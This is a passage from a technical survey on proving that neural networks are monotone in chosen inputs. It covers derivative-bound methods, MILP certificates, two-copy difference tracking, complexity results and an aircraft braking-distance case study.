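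Splitting the square at x1 = 0.5 fixes whether the second ReLU is active on each half. The derivative with respect to x1 is 1 on the left half and −1 on the right. A derivative that is negative throughout a region disproves monotonicity. Any two points in the right half that differ only in x1 form a counterexample, including the earlier pair (0.5, 0) and (1, 0).

The signs of the derivatives can prove monotonicity even when a ReLU is undecided. If the second ReLU had an output weight of −0.4 instead of −1, the derivative in x1 would be 1 − 0.8·d2, which is at least 0.2 in either state. The network x + ReLU(y − x), which Hjort and Rezine used to show the limits of splitting, has derivatives 1 − d in x and d in y. Neither is ever negative, which proves without any splits that the network is monotone in both inputs.

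Several undecided ReLUs cause more trouble, because the intervals let their states vary independently. Consider

g(x) = 2·ReLU(x − 0.4) − ReLU(x − 0.6), with 0 ≤ x ≤ 1.

The slope of g is 0, then 2, then 1, so g is monotone. But the interval bound on 2·d1 − d2 is [−1, 2]. The value −1 would require the second ReLU to be on while the first is off, which no x allows. Here one split at x = 0.5 is enough to prove monotonicity, because the bounds become [0, 2] on the left and [1, 2] on the right.

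The product formula can also include too many slopes at a kink. The network ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) equals t, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but at t = 0 the formula allows any slope from 0 to 2. The extra slopes can make a proof of monotonicity fail, but they never let the method prove a false claim.

### RecurJac

With more than one hidden layer, the verifier has to multiply two uncertain quantities. Let s be the derivative of the output with respect to some hidden neuron, d the derivative of that neuron's ReLU, and w a known weight. The neuron contributes s·d·w to the next product, where d depends on the state of the neuron's own ReLU and s depends on the states of later ones.

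*RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018) works backwards from the output and treats neurons differently depending on whether the sign of s is known. If s is never negative and w is positive, the smallest possible d gives the smallest s·d·w, whatever s is. The program can then replace d with this number, merge the two neighbouring weight matrices and apply the same procedure to the resulting network, which has one layer fewer. This recursion gives the method its name. The program uses the interval for s only where s can have either sign. The method also works for smooth activations, whose slope has a range instead of the two values 0 and 1. For example, if the input of a tanh neuron lies between −1 and 1, its slope lies between 0.42 and 1.

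RecurJac takes at most H times as long as Fast-Lip, an earlier method without the recursion. For a ten-layer image classifier with up to 2,048 neurons per layer, RecurJac took 10.5 seconds on one processor core and Fast-Lip took 2.4 seconds.

Zhang and colleagues did not test monotonicity directly, but one of their experiments is closely related. For networks that classify handwritten digits, with 20 neurons in each hidden layer, they measured how far they could enlarge a region around an image while still proving the sign of at least one derivative. The average radius shrank steadily as the number of layers rose from 2 to 10. For the two-layer network it was infinite, so over the whole input space there is at least one pixel for which increasing its value only raises, or only lowers, the network's score for the digit 1. A lender could not use such a result directly, because it needs the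 score to be monotone in specific inputs that it chooses.

### Linear bounds and the test on income data

Shi and colleagues tighten the step at which RecurJac falls back on intervals. Suppose that s lies between −1.5 and 1.5 and the ReLU is undecided. RecurJac then bounds the product s·d by the constants −1.5 and 1.5. Shi and colleagues use two sloping lines instead:

(s − 1.5)/2 ≤ s·d ≤ (s + 1.5)/2.

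At s = 1, the lines give [−0.25, 1.25], while the true range is [0, 1]. Provably, no other linear bounds are tighter. The lines still depend on s, so the verifier can substitute the definition of s and continue towards the output, as CROWN does for ordinary bounds. For a network with one hidden layer, s is a known weight, so both methods give the same bounds on each derivative.

Most of their experiments concern the Lipschitz constant, a number L such that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. L depends on the sizes of the derivatives, not their signs, but the results show how fast the bounds loosen as layers are added. With 32 neurons per layer, RecurJac's bound on L was 15 for two layers and 195 for eight. For the eight-layer network, the simpler method of multiplying the norms of the weight matrices gave a tighter bound of 181, and the sloping lines gave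 36.

Larger input sets have a similar effect. On a three-layer network with 64 neurons per layer, enlarging the input set's radius from 0.01 to 0.2 raised RecurJac's bound from 15 to 65 and the newer method's from 15 to 40. Some of this growth may be real, since a larger region can contain steeper points. But a monotonicity proof usually has to cover the whole domain, which is the hardest case for both methods.

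The newer method can also split undecided ReLUs, which reduced the bound of 40 to 33. However, each split changes only the range of the ReLU being split. For g, this would keep the impossible case in which the first ReLU is off and the second is on, so such splits cannot prove that g is monotone, although a single split of the input can.

Shi and colleagues tested monotonicity on Adult, a public dataset for predicting whether a person has a high income. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons and took the first 100 people in the test set. For each person and each of five numerical features, they varied the feature over its whole range in the data, kept the person's other features fixed, and bounded the derivative of the high-income output. The table gives the share of people for whom each method proved that this output increases with the feature.

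| Feature | RecurJac | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 32% | 40% |
| Education level | 55% | 58% |
| Capital gain | 0% | 5% |
| Capital loss | 4% | 7% |
| Hours per week | 95% | 98% |

Neither method proved a decrease for any person. The remaining cases are undecided because the output may fall somewhere or the bounds may be too loose. Shi and colleagues conclude that the network learned little monotonicity in capital gains and losses, but the test cannot show this without counterexamples.

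A high percentage also doesn't prove much about the network as a whole, because the 98 proofs for working hours cover only 98 lines through the input space. In *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2020) trained a network on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal records in which the predicted risk should rise with four of the 13 features. Along the lines through one person's data, the score was monotone in each of the four features. But they found another input with lower values for these features, the same values for all the others, and a higher score.

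### An exact certificate for one hidden layer

Intervals lose track of which combinations of ReLU states can occur together. Liu and colleagues keep track of them by giving the problem to a MILP solver. Their basic case is a network with one hidden layer,

f(x) = Σ a_j · ReLU(w_j·x + b_j).

Its derivative in input i is the sum of a_j · w_ji · z_j, where z_j is 1 if ReLU j is on and 0 if it is off. The solver computes the smallest value of this sum,

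U = min Σ a_j · w_ji · z_j,

over all x in the box and all z_j in {0, 1} that satisfy

w_j·x + b_j ≤ u_j · z_j and w_j·x + b_j ≥ l_j · (1 − z_j),

where l_j and u_j are bounds on the ReLU's input. These constraints force z_j to be 1 where that input is positive and 0 where it is negative. If U ≥ 0, the network is monotone in input i. The objective contains only the switches, so this program needs no variables for the ReLU outputs, unlike the MILP encoding used for reachability.

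In the example network, the objective for x1 is z1 − 2·z2, and the solver can reach its minimum of −1 at any point with x1 ≥ 0.5. The objective for x2 is z1. Its minimum is 0, at the corner (0, 0), where the input of the first ReLU is zero and the constraints allow either state. Since the minimum is not negative, the proof succeeds for x2. The method also proves that g is monotone without a manual split. Setting z2 = 1 requires x ≥ 0.6, which forces z1 = 1, so the minimum of 2·z1 − z2 is 0.

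The solver can treat a ReLU as either on or off when its input is zero, which can cause a false alarm in contrived networks. For example, if we write ReLU(x − 0.5) as 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) − ReLU(x − 0.5), the solver can turn the first copy off and the second on at x = 0.5 and report a derivative of −1, even though the function never decreases. Two ReLUs are unlikely to switch at exactly the same place in a trained network.

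Certifying a network with 100 hidden neurons on COMPAS took less than four seconds on a 48-core computer. Liu and colleagues consider exact solutions impractical for problems with around 1,000 integer variables. But a solver that runs out of time still returns a lower bound on U, and the proof is complete if that bound is not negative.

### Why deep networks are cut into blocks

In a deeper network, the derivative contains products of switches from different layers, with one product for each path. A MILP objective must be linear, so Liu and colleagues would have to replace each product with a new binary variable. Three hidden layers of 20 neurons each give 20 · 20 · 20 = 8,000 paths. They expect that current solvers would be unable to solve such a problem within an hour.

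Part of this explosion comes from the encoding. If a partial derivative s lies between L and U, with L ≤ 0 ≤ U, four linear constraints express v = s·z exactly:

L·z ≤ v ≤ U·z and s − U·(1 − z) ≤ v ≤ s − L·(1 − z).

This needs one new variable per neuron and derivative instead of one per path, but the number of case distinctions can still grow exponentially. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, LipMIP, an exact mixed-integer program for Lipschitz constants, took 16 seconds on a three-layer network with 32 neurons per layer and did not finish within 1,000 seconds on one with 64 neurons per layer.

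Liu and colleagues instead split the network into two-layer blocks and certify each block separately. A composition of monotone functions is monotone, so if every block passes, the network is monotone. A monotone network can still fail this test. Suppose the first block computes h = 1 − x and the second computes 1 − h. The network returns x, which is increasing, but both blocks are decreasing and fail.

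Single-layer blocks would be even easier to check, since the verifier would only need the signs of the weights, but far fewer networks would pass. The two-layer test accepts networks with many negative paths as long as other paths outweigh them. In one certified network, 42,972 of 100,000 paths were negative.

The blocks must also allow inputs that need not be monotone, so Liu and colleagues disconnect the monotone inputs from half the neurons at the end of each block and apply the test only to the other half. Ordinary training does not enforce this structure or make the blocks monotone, so for deep networks the certificate is mainly useful for models trained to pass it.

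### Smooth networks and LipVor

Smooth activations such as tanh and sigmoid have no on and off states for a MILP solver to enumerate. Liu and colleagues suggest bounding the activation's slope by a step function, with a binary variable for each step of each neuron. More steps make the bound tighter but the program larger.

Wurm shows that checking monotonicity is ∀ℝ-hard for sigmoid networks. This means it is at least as hard as deciding whether a formula made of polynomial inequalities holds for all real numbers, which is probably harder than any problem in co-NP. Wurm thinks this explains why existing checkers either handle only piecewise linear networks or are incomplete.

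Polo-Molina, Alfaya and Portela (2024), in *A Mathematical Certification for Positivity Conditions in Neural Networks*, use sampled derivatives instead. To cover the points between the samples, their algorithm, LipVor, also needs a Lipschitz constant L for the derivative itself. If the derivative at a sample p is s > 0, it stays positive at every point less than s/L away from p. Each such sample therefore certifies a ball around it, and the network is monotone if the balls cover the domain.

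To check this, LipVor divides the domain into Voronoi cells. A sample's cell contains all points that are at least as close to that sample as to any other. Each cell has flat sides, so its farthest point from the sample is a corner. If every ball reaches beyond the farthest corner of its cell, the balls cover the whole domain. Otherwise, LipVor adds the farthest corner of an uncovered cell as a new sample and repeats the check.

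For example, suppose a network has one input between 0 and 1, L = 2, and the slope is 0.6 at both 0.25 and 0.75. Each ball has a radius of 0.3, and every point in a cell is within 0.25 of that cell's sample, so two samples complete the proof. If we knew only that L is at most 4, the radius would be 0.15, and we would need four samples with the same slopes. With n inputs, halving the radius multiplies the number of balls needed by about 2^n.

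Polo-Molina and colleagues derive L with a formula that multiplies squared norms of the weight matrices, so L can grow exponentially with depth. No finite L exists for a ReLU network, because its slope jumps at every kink.

LipVor stops at any sample where the slope is below a chosen threshold ε > 0. The threshold ensures that it always finishes, but a slope between 0 and ε does not disprove monotonicity. For example, a network that ignores an input has zero slope in that input and is monotone by the usual definition, but LipVor would reject the network at the first sample.

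Both of LipVor's test networks are small. One has a single hidden layer of ten tanh neurons and predicts the temperature of a heated rod from position and time. It should be monotone in time. LipVor found the first counterexample after 22 steps and had certified about two thirds of the domain after 700. After Polo-Molina and colleagues retrained the network on the counterexamples, LipVor certified the whole domain in 581 steps. The other network has two hidden layers of five neurons and rates job applicants from four test scores. LipVor certified it in 423 steps.

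For inputs between 0 and 1, Polo-Molina and colleagues prove that the number of steps is at most

(2·(L + ε) / (√π · ε))^n · Γ(n/2 + 1),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial. With L = 0.91 and ε = 0.1, as for the job applicants, this gives about 34,000 steps for four inputs, far more than the 423 that LipVor needed. With ten inputs and the same L and ε, it gives more than four trillion. Even if the real number were a hundred times lower, credit models with dozens of inputs would be out of reach.

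### Derivative bounds from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on derivative bounds comes largely from researchers who use networks to solve differential equations or control machines. *Trustworthy AI in numerics* (2025) gives algorithms that bound derivatives of any order over a box by expanding the chain rule and propagating bounds from layer to layer. *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks* (2026) combines local bounds on a network and its derivatives into certified integrals over the domain. A monotonicity proof does not need the integrals, because the derivative must have the right sign at every point, not just on average.

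The interval rule is also still used. *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* (2026), which covers networks that map functions to functions, divides the domain into cells. In each cell, it multiplies the range of the activation's slope by the range of the incoming derivative, taking the smallest and largest of the four products of their endpoints as the new bounds. The rule works for any activation whose slope can be bounded, but it ignores the same dependencies between neurons as the interval bounds on g do.

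Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, keep more of these dependencies. They bound each derivative by linear functions of the network's input, for smooth as well as piecewise linear activations. The difficult step is again the product of two uncertain quantities p and q. If p is at least p0 and q is at least q0, then (p − p0)·(q − q0) cannot be negative, so

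p·q ≥ p0·q + q0·p − p0·q0.

The right-hand side is linear in p and q, so the verifier can continue with linear bounds. Where these bounds are too loose, it splits the domain into smaller simplices (triangles in two dimensions) and processes many of them at once on a graphics processor.

The method verified a tanh network with hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons in 145 seconds, using about 9,000 regions. dReal, a solver for nonlinear formulas, timed out on the same network. A smaller network with two layers of 64 neurons took three million regions and 36 minutes, so size was not the main difficulty. These tests concerned barrier functions, whose condition combines the network's gradient with the physics of the controlled system. Vertovec and colleagues did not test monotonicity, but their bounds would apply directly, since checking it requires only the sign of one entry of the gradient.

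## Proving monotonicity by comparing two copies of the network

A verifier can also check the definition of monotonicity directly, without derivatives. It runs two copies of the network, gives the second copy a larger value of one input, and bounds the difference between the outputs. This turns monotonicity into a reachability question, so the methods from the earlier sections apply. Many of them work poorly here, however, because the difference is exactly zero when both copies receive the same input.

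### The combined network

Let e_i be the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. The combined network

g(x, t) = f(x + t·e_i) − f(x), with t ≥ 0,

takes an input x and an increase t, and returns the resulting change in the output. The original network f is monotone in input i exactly when g is never negative, for all x and t that keep both points inside the domain. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* calls this kind of construction self-composition. The braking-distance and wildfire checks in the next section also use it.

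For x1 in the example network, the first ReLU is on in both copies and contributes t, and x2 cancels. This leaves

g = t − ReLU(2·(x1 + t) − 1) + ReLU(2·x1 − 1).

| Second ReLU at x1 | Second ReLU at x1 + t | g | Smallest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | t | 0 |
| off | on | 1 − 2·x1 − t | −0.5 |
| on | on | −t | −0.5 |

The ReLU cannot be on at x1 and off at x1 + t, so there is no fourth case. The minimum of g is −0.5, at x1 = 0.5 and t = 0.5 for any x2. An exact method therefore finds the size of the worst drop as well as a counterexample. If f were a credit score, raising x1 could lower an applicant's score by at most 0.5 points. When x2 increases by t instead, the combined network is g = t, which is never negative.

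### Twice the ReLUs and no margin

The first drawback of this method is that g has 2n ReLUs instead of n, and so up to 4^n activation patterns instead of 2^n. Many of these patterns cannot occur, like the missing fourth case above, but the solver has to rule them out. It can save some of this work by sharing bounds between the copies, provided the query declares them identical. Version 2.0 of the VNN-LIB format, which Daggitt (2025) announced in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, allows this declaration. Ladner and colleagues report that at the 2026 competition, tools could read most benchmarks in the new format and used the old version for the rest. A tool may still read the declaration without using it to share bounds.

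The second drawback is that g(x, 0) = 0 for every x, so the claim g ≥ 0 leaves no margin for imprecise bounds, whereas the claim f < 1.6 leaves a margin of 0.1. Bounding the copies separately fails even for x2, because the exact range of each copy is [0, 1.5] and the difference of the two ranges is [−1.5, 1.5]. Smaller boxes help only partly. Take a box in the left half of the square where x1, x2 and t each vary by w, and let t0 be the smallest t in the box. Separate bounds then give g ≥ t0 − 2w, which proves the claim if w is at most t0/2. If t0 = 0, the bound is −2w, which is negative however small the box is.

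Linear bounds in terms of the shared inputs are tighter, but still too loose to prove monotonicity. When x2 rises, both copies of the second ReLU receive the same input, 2·x1 − 1, so their outputs cancel. But a verifier that relaxes each ReLU to its own triangle allows one copy to return 0.5 and the other 0 when x1 = 0.5. The best bound it can find is g ≥ t − 0.5.

We can fix this here by splitting the square at x1 = 0.5. For a general ReLU network, a complete verifier can split on every undecided ReLU in both copies until g is linear in each case, and then find the minimum exactly. The query must be g < 0, because g ≤ 0 has the useless solution t = 0. In practice, rounding can still turn a minimum of zero into a tiny negative number. We can allow for this by proving g ≥ −ε for a small ε, but that shows only that an increase never lowers the output by more than ε.

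### Tracking the difference

Banerjee, Xu and Singh (2024), in *Input-Relational Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, avoid much of this slack by bounding the difference between the two copies at every neuron. Let Δ be the value in the second copy minus the value in the first. An affine layer multiplies the vector of differences by W, and the bias cancels. For a ReLU whose input difference is Δ:

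- if the ReLU is on in both copies, its output difference is also Δ;
- if it is off in both, the output difference is 0;
- otherwise, the output difference lies between 0 and Δ.

At t = 0 every difference is zero, and as long as the sign of each Δ is known, so are the bounds.

When x2 rises by t in the example network, the input of the first ReLU also rises by t and the input of the second does not change. The output differences are t and 0, so g = t, which proves monotonicity in x2 without any split. When x1 rises by t, the input of the second ReLU rises by 2t and its output rises by between 0 and 2t, so g lies between −t and t. This result is inconclusive, as expected, because the network is not monotone in x1. Difference tracking also succeeds on Hjort and Rezine's network, x + ReLU(y − x). Raising x by t lowers the ReLU's input by t and its output by at most t, so the network's output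 never falls.

These are the derivative bounds from the previous section multiplied by t, because a ReLU's output difference is its input difference times some slope between 0 and 1. For smooth activations such as tanh, Banerjee and colleagues use the smallest and largest slopes in the same way. Difference tracking can also use what is known about each copy. For example, if a ReLU is off in the first copy and on in the second, the output difference is exactly the second copy's value.

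Their method, DiffPoly, uses linear functions instead of plain intervals. For each neuron, it stores lower and upper linear bounds on the value in each copy and on the difference between the two values, six bounds in total, and substitutes backwards through the layers as DeepPoly does. In the paper's worked example, tracking the difference lowers the upper bound on one ReLU's output difference from 20.625 to 6. Banerjee and colleagues credit the idea of tracking differences to ITNE, an earlier verifier for whole-domain robustness, but DiffPoly's rules cover more cases and more activation functions.

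The full verifier, RaVeN, passes these bounds to a MILP solver together with the usual relaxations of each copy. It uses integer variables only for the output condition, so their number does not grow with the number of neurons. In the worked example, the property to prove is that no single perturbation, added to two given inputs, makes the network misclassify both. The proof succeeds if a certain minimum is at least 0. An earlier method that links the two runs only at the input layer gives −5.306. Linking them through constraints at every layer gives −1.564, and adding the difference bounds gives 0, which proves the property.

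### RaVeN's monotonicity experiments

Banerjee and colleagues tested monotonicity on two small networks. The first is a tanh network with 980 parameters, trained on Adult, the income dataset from the previous section, with five monotone features. They used it to compare RaVeN with Pasado, a tool that bounds derivatives. The second is a ReLU network with 312 parameters that predicts Boston house prices and was trained to be monotone. They tested one of its features at 98 data points, comparing DiffPoly alone with the exact method of Liu and colleagues. DiffPoly and RaVeN both split each input region ten times.

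| Network | Method | Proved, small regions | Proved, large regions | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, tanh | Pasado | 94% | 2% | 36.7 s |
| Adult, tanh | RaVeN | 92% | 66% | 4.2 s |
| Boston, ReLU | Liu and colleagues | 98 of 98 | 98 of 98 | 0.25 s |
| Boston, ReLU | DiffPoly | 96 of 98 | 95 of 98 | 0.02 s |

DiffPoly alone took 0.87 seconds on the Adult network and proved about as much as Pasado.

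RaVeN proved far more than the derivative-based tool on large regions, which matter most for monotonicity. But these proofs all cover regions around data points, not the whole domain, and on the smaller network the exact method missed nothing and took only a quarter of a second. No one has tested whether difference tracking can certify a credit model of realistic size over its whole domain.

Later work on comparing several runs of a network has mostly examined properties other than monotonicity. *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (2024), for example, adjusts the bounds of several runs jointly, but its tests cover perturbations shared by several inputs and the number of errors in a string of classified digits.

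### Splitting on the sign of a difference

Difference tracking loses its main advantage when a hidden neuron's difference can have either sign. This happens in deeper networks, where raising one input can raise some neurons and lower others. If Δ lies between l < 0 and u > 0, DiffPoly encloses the ReLU's output difference between two sloping lines:

l·(u − Δ)/(u − l) ≤ output difference ≤ u·(Δ − l)/(u − l).

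With l = −1 and u = 1, these lines allow the outputs to differ by up to 0.5 even when Δ = 0, so the slack at t = 0 returns.

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes it by splitting on the sign of Δ. One case assumes Δ ≥ 0 and the other Δ ≤ 0, and the bounds meet at zero in both cases. Their tool, SABRE, uses the underlying linear program to estimate which difference to split first. In a small example, splitting an ordinary ReLU gives an output difference between −0.15 and 0.15, while splitting on the sign of its difference raises the lower limit to −0.067.

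On 817 robustness problems, SABRE solved more and took less time than methods that split ordinary ReLUs. Fukuda and colleagues did not test it on monotonicity, although monotonicity proofs should benefit even more from tight bounds at zero. SABRE is also incomplete, because the sign of a difference does not determine its size. For the monotone function 2·ReLU(x − 0.4) − ReLU(x − 0.6) from the previous section, the differences in both ReLUs are known to be non-negative, but the lower bound on the total difference is still −t. As with derivatives, splitting the input range at x = 0.5 proves monotonicity, since any increase that crosses 0.5 can be made in two steps, one on each side.

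### One formalism for several properties

Boetius and Leue show how to verify monotonicity and several related hyperproperties without a specialised tool, by turning them into ordinary range checks for existing verifiers. They add two small auxiliary networks, built by hand so that they are exact. The first takes a point from a box and generates the inputs to be compared. Each input then goes through its own copy of the original network. The second auxiliary network takes these inputs and their outputs, and returns a number that is non-negative exactly when they satisfy the property. The verifier only has to prove that this number is never negative on the box.

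This also solves a technical problem with g. Its inputs must satisfy x_i + t ≤ 1 in the example, which describes a triangle, while many verifiers accept only boxes. The first auxiliary network can instead take two free values a and b for input i and sort them, using

min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b) and max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b).

One copy of f receives the smaller value and the other the larger, and both receive the same values for all other inputs. The box then has n + 1 dimensions for a network with n inputs.

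| Property | Inputs compared | Number that must not be negative |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | x with min(a, b) and x with max(a, b) in position i | second output minus first output |
| Whole-domain robustness | x and a point at most δ away in each coordinate | ε minus the largest change in any output |
| Lipschitz continuity | any two inputs | K times the largest input change, minus the largest output change |
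| Dependency fairness | one input for each value of a sensitive attribute | positive or zero if some class has the top score in every copy |

Whole-domain robustness is easier to prove with loose bounds than monotonicity is, because it holds with a margin of ε when the two inputs coincide, where monotonicity has no margin. In the example network, changing each input by at most δ changes the output by at most 2δ, so if we allow a change of ε = 3δ, the margin is always at least δ. The Lipschitz property, like monotonicity, has no margin when the inputs coincide.

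Dependency fairness requires that people who differ only in the sensitive attribute receive the same class. Checking it for an attribute with ten values requires ten copies of the network. Boetius and Leue consider this criterion too simple, because any network that never sees the attribute satisfies it, however much its other inputs reveal about that attribute. Khedr and Shoukry had already used two copies to check a fairness property in *CertiFair* (2022), where they call the combined copies a product network. According to Banerjee and colleagues, that method loses precision because it treats the copies as independent.

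Boetius and Leue report no experiments. They suggest α,β-CROWN as a promising verifier because it accepts arbitrary computational graphs, but Banerjee and colleagues state that it cannot verify monotonicity. Both can be right if Banerjee and colleagues mean running the tool on each copy separately, as they did for other properties. Neither paper reports a test of α,β-CROWN on the merged network, so it is unclear how far the tool's splitting could make up for the missing difference bounds.

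### Discrete inputs, decisions and other orders

Comparing two copies also works where derivatives give the wrong answer or do not exist. Suppose x1 in the example network is a yes-or-no input, so it can only be 0 or 1. The output is x2 in both cases, so the network is monotone in x1. The derivative test fails because the slope is −1 between 0.5 and 1, where there are no valid inputs. The two-copy check only has to compare f(0, x2) with f(1, x2).

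If an input takes only whole-number values, comparing each value with the next is enough, because a larger increase is a series of single steps. This fixes t at 1 and excludes t = 0, so the proof may have a margin.

Monotonicity can also apply when the network's output is discrete, such as a class. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, considers rules which require that if the network assigns x to class i, and y is at least as large as x in a given order, then the network also assigns y to class i. For example, a lender might require that an approved applicant stay approved if their income rises. A class label has no useful derivative, but we can express the rule directly using two copies of the network and a condition on their scores.

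The order in these rules can be any order of the form

Ax ≤ Ay,

where A is a matrix and the inequality has to hold in every row. Ordinary monotonicity in one input is a special case, in which two rows for each of the other inputs force it to stay equal. Another choice of A allows an amount to move from one input to another. In the example network, moving t from x1 to x2 never lowers the output, because x2 rises by t while min(x1, 1 − x1) falls by at most t. The network is therefore monotone in this order although it is not monotone in x1.

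On a box, we can use derivatives to check monotonicity under such orders if we know the directions that generate them. Here the derivative in the direction (−1, 1) is 2·d2, where d2 is the state of the second ReLU, so the derivative is never negative. But a matrix with many rows can have very many generating directions, whereas the two-copy encoding uses the inequalities directly.

### Why checking monotonicity is co-NP-complete

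Deciding whether a ReLU network is monotonic in one input is co-NP-complete, like proving output limits. In co-NP, every "no" answer has short evidence that is quick to check. The argument that places reachability in NP also provides this evidence for monotonicity, but with two activation patterns, one for each copy of the network on a counterexample.

The hardness half, in the paper on security properties by Wurm (2026), starts from a 3-SAT formula with n variables and m clauses. The first step gives each variable an input z_a and represents the variable by

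2·ReLU(z_a − ½) − 2·ReLU(z_a − 1).

This expression is 0 up to z_a = ½, rises to 1 at z_a = 1, and stays there. A mirrored expression, which is 1 at z_a = 0 and 0 from ½ upwards, represents the negation. At ½ both are 0, so the variable and its negation both count as false. Intermediate values therefore give no advantage, unlike in the flawed 2017 construction described earlier.

The next layer adds up the three entries of each clause to get s, and caps the sum at 1 by computing ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1). Let M(z) be the total over all clauses. If every input is 0 or 1, M(z) is the number of satisfied clauses. For any other input, M(z) is at most the number of clauses satisfied after rounding each input to 0 or 1. The network

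ĝ(z) = ReLU(M(z) − (m − 1))

is therefore zero everywhere if the formula has no solution, and reaches 1 if it has one.

The last step, outlined in the first section, adds an input t between 0 and 1 and returns ReLU(ĝ(z) − t). This output is monotone in t exactly when ĝ is zero everywhere, that is, when the formula has no solution.

A formula with one variable a shows both outcomes. If its two clauses require a and "not a", at most one can contribute to M(z), so M(z) never exceeds 1 and ĝ(z) = ReLU(M(z) − 1) is always zero. The final network is constant and therefore monotone. Without the second clause, z = 1 gives ĝ(z) = 1, and the output is 1 − t, which decreases in t. M needs only 4n + 2m + 1 nodes, or 1,201 for a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses.

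Wurm credits the co-NP-completeness result for ReLU networks to the 2025 paper on extracted rules, which covers the more general orders Ax ≤ Ay. The paper's hardness proof shows that a similar network is zero everywhere if the formula has no solution, but does not specify the order. The argument works for A = 0, where every input counts as at most every other, because a network monotone in this order must be constant. Hardness for that order does not by itself imply hardness for monotonicity in a single input, which the 2026 construction covers explicitly.

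The 2025 paper also shows that the problem remains hard when inputs are discrete. It considers networks with inputs of 0 or 1 and step activations, and calls a network monotone if changing any set of inputs from 0 to 1 never lowers the output. Suppose a network computes a formula that is false when every variable is true. If some assignment satisfies the formula, the network outputs 1 there, but changing the remaining 0s to 1s lowers the output to 0, so the network is not monotone. If no assignment satisfies the formula, the network always outputs 0 and is monotone. Checking monotonicity therefore determines whether the formula is satisfiable.

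The ∀ℝ-hardness result for sigmoid-type activations from the previous section uses the same construction. The last step of the construction works for any activation that allows a network like ĝ, so the known hardness of reachability carries over to monotonicity. But the co-NP membership argument requires piecewise-linear activations, and the paper gives no upper bound on the complexity for sigmoid networks. DiffPoly and RaVeN can still prove monotonicity for many sigmoid networks, but a network they fail to verify may still be monotone.

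## Monotonicity checks in three engineering applications

The monotonicity tests described so far used public datasets or small demonstration networks. Engineers have also checked networks that estimate an aircraft's braking distance, predict how long its bearings will last and detect wildfires from the air. None of these studies proves that the network is monotone over its whole domain, so their value depends on what engineers can do with a partial result.

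### Braking distance and the state of the brakes

Aircraft makers have numerical models that calculate physical quantities accurately but too slowly to run on board. A small neural network can approximate such a model. *Vers la certification des systèmes avioniques basés sur l'apprentissage automatique* (Vidot, 2022), a thesis from Airbus and the Toulouse research institute IRIT, examines a network that estimates braking distance. The estimate must not get shorter when the brakes get worse. Otherwise the network could predict that an aircraft would stop sooner if one of its brakes burst.

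The aircraft has four brakes, each in one of five modes. From best to worst, these are normal, altered, emergency, burst and released. One state of the brakes is worse than another if at least one brake is in a worse mode and none is in a better one. The requirement does not apply to two states if one brake is in a worse mode in the first and another is in a worse mode in the second.

For each mode, the network receives the number of brakes in that mode and the difference between the left and right sides, rather than the mode of each brake. If one left brake goes from normal to altered, the count of normal brakes falls from 4 to 3, the count of altered brakes rises from 0 to 1, and both differences change too. These four inputs change at once and in different directions, so the sign of a single derivative cannot express the requirement. The inputs are also restricted to whole numbers.

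Vidot therefore lists the possible states. The inputs encode which two modes occur on each side, but not which brake is in which mode, so there are 15 combinations per side and 225 states in total. These include 10,800 pairs of a better and a worse state. Each pair has its own MILP, which contains two copies of the network. The ten brake inputs are constants, set to the better state in one copy and the worse state in the other. The other five inputs, three discrete and two continuous, are variables shared by both copies. The network has hidden layers of 30 and 29 ReLUs, so each MILP contains 118 ReLUs.

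### Bounding the share of the input space that fails

Vidot's algorithm measures how much of the input space violates the requirement, whereas an ordinary verifier would stop at the first counterexample. The algorithm divides the space into cells, each consisting of a pair of brake states and a range for every other input, and runs up to two searches per cell.

The solver first searches the cell for inputs at which the worse brakes give a distance shorter by at least a small margin ε. If it finds none, the requirement holds throughout the cell, apart from violations smaller than ε. If it finds some, it then searches the cell for inputs that satisfy the requirement. If there are none, the requirement fails throughout the cell. Otherwise the cell is mixed, and the algorithm splits it into smaller cells for the next round.

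The cells that fail throughout give a lower bound on the share of the space where monotonicity fails. Adding the mixed cells gives an upper bound. With N_t for the number of cells that the whole space would have at the fineness of round t,

lower_t = lower_(t−1) + (new failing cells)/N_t and upper_t = lower_t + (mixed cells)/N_t.

Suppose we want to know how often raising x1 by exactly 0.4 lowers the example network's output. The starting value of x1 lies between 0 and 0.6, and the output falls whenever that value is above 0.3, which is half of the range. In round 1 the whole range is one mixed cell, so the bounds are 0 and 100%. Splitting it into thirds gives one cell where the requirement holds, one where it fails and a mixed one in the middle, which narrows the bounds to 33% and 67%. Splitting the mixed cell into thirds narrows them to 44% and 56%.

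For the braking network, the algorithm started with the 10,800 pairs of brake states. It then split the mixed cells by the values of the other discrete inputs and, in the last three rounds, by smaller and smaller ranges of the two continuous inputs.

| Round | Cells in the whole space | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,800 | 0.03% | 11.57% |
| 2 | 259,200 | 0.45% | 4.11% |
| 3 | 6,480,000 | 1.12% | 1.95% |
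| 4 | 25,920,000 | 1.29% | 1.72% |
| 5 | 103,680,000 | 1.39% | 1.61% |

Round 1 proves the requirement for about 88% of the pairs, whatever the other five inputs are. Later rounds revisit only mixed cells, so the percentages imply that the solver examined fewer than a million cells in total. The analysis took less than ten hours on a laptop.

The final figure, between 1.39% and 1.61%, weights every cell equally, so one brake going from normal to altered counts as much as all four going from normal to released. It is therefore not the chance of a violation in flight. It also doesn't measure how much shorter the estimate becomes. Vidot proposes summing the sizes of the violations as a next step.

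The algorithm also needs a rule for timeouts. As written, it counts a cell as monotone whenever the search for a violation ends without finding one, even if the solver ran out of time before proving that none exists. A sound version would treat a cell as mixed if its search timed out.

### Remaining useful life of bearings

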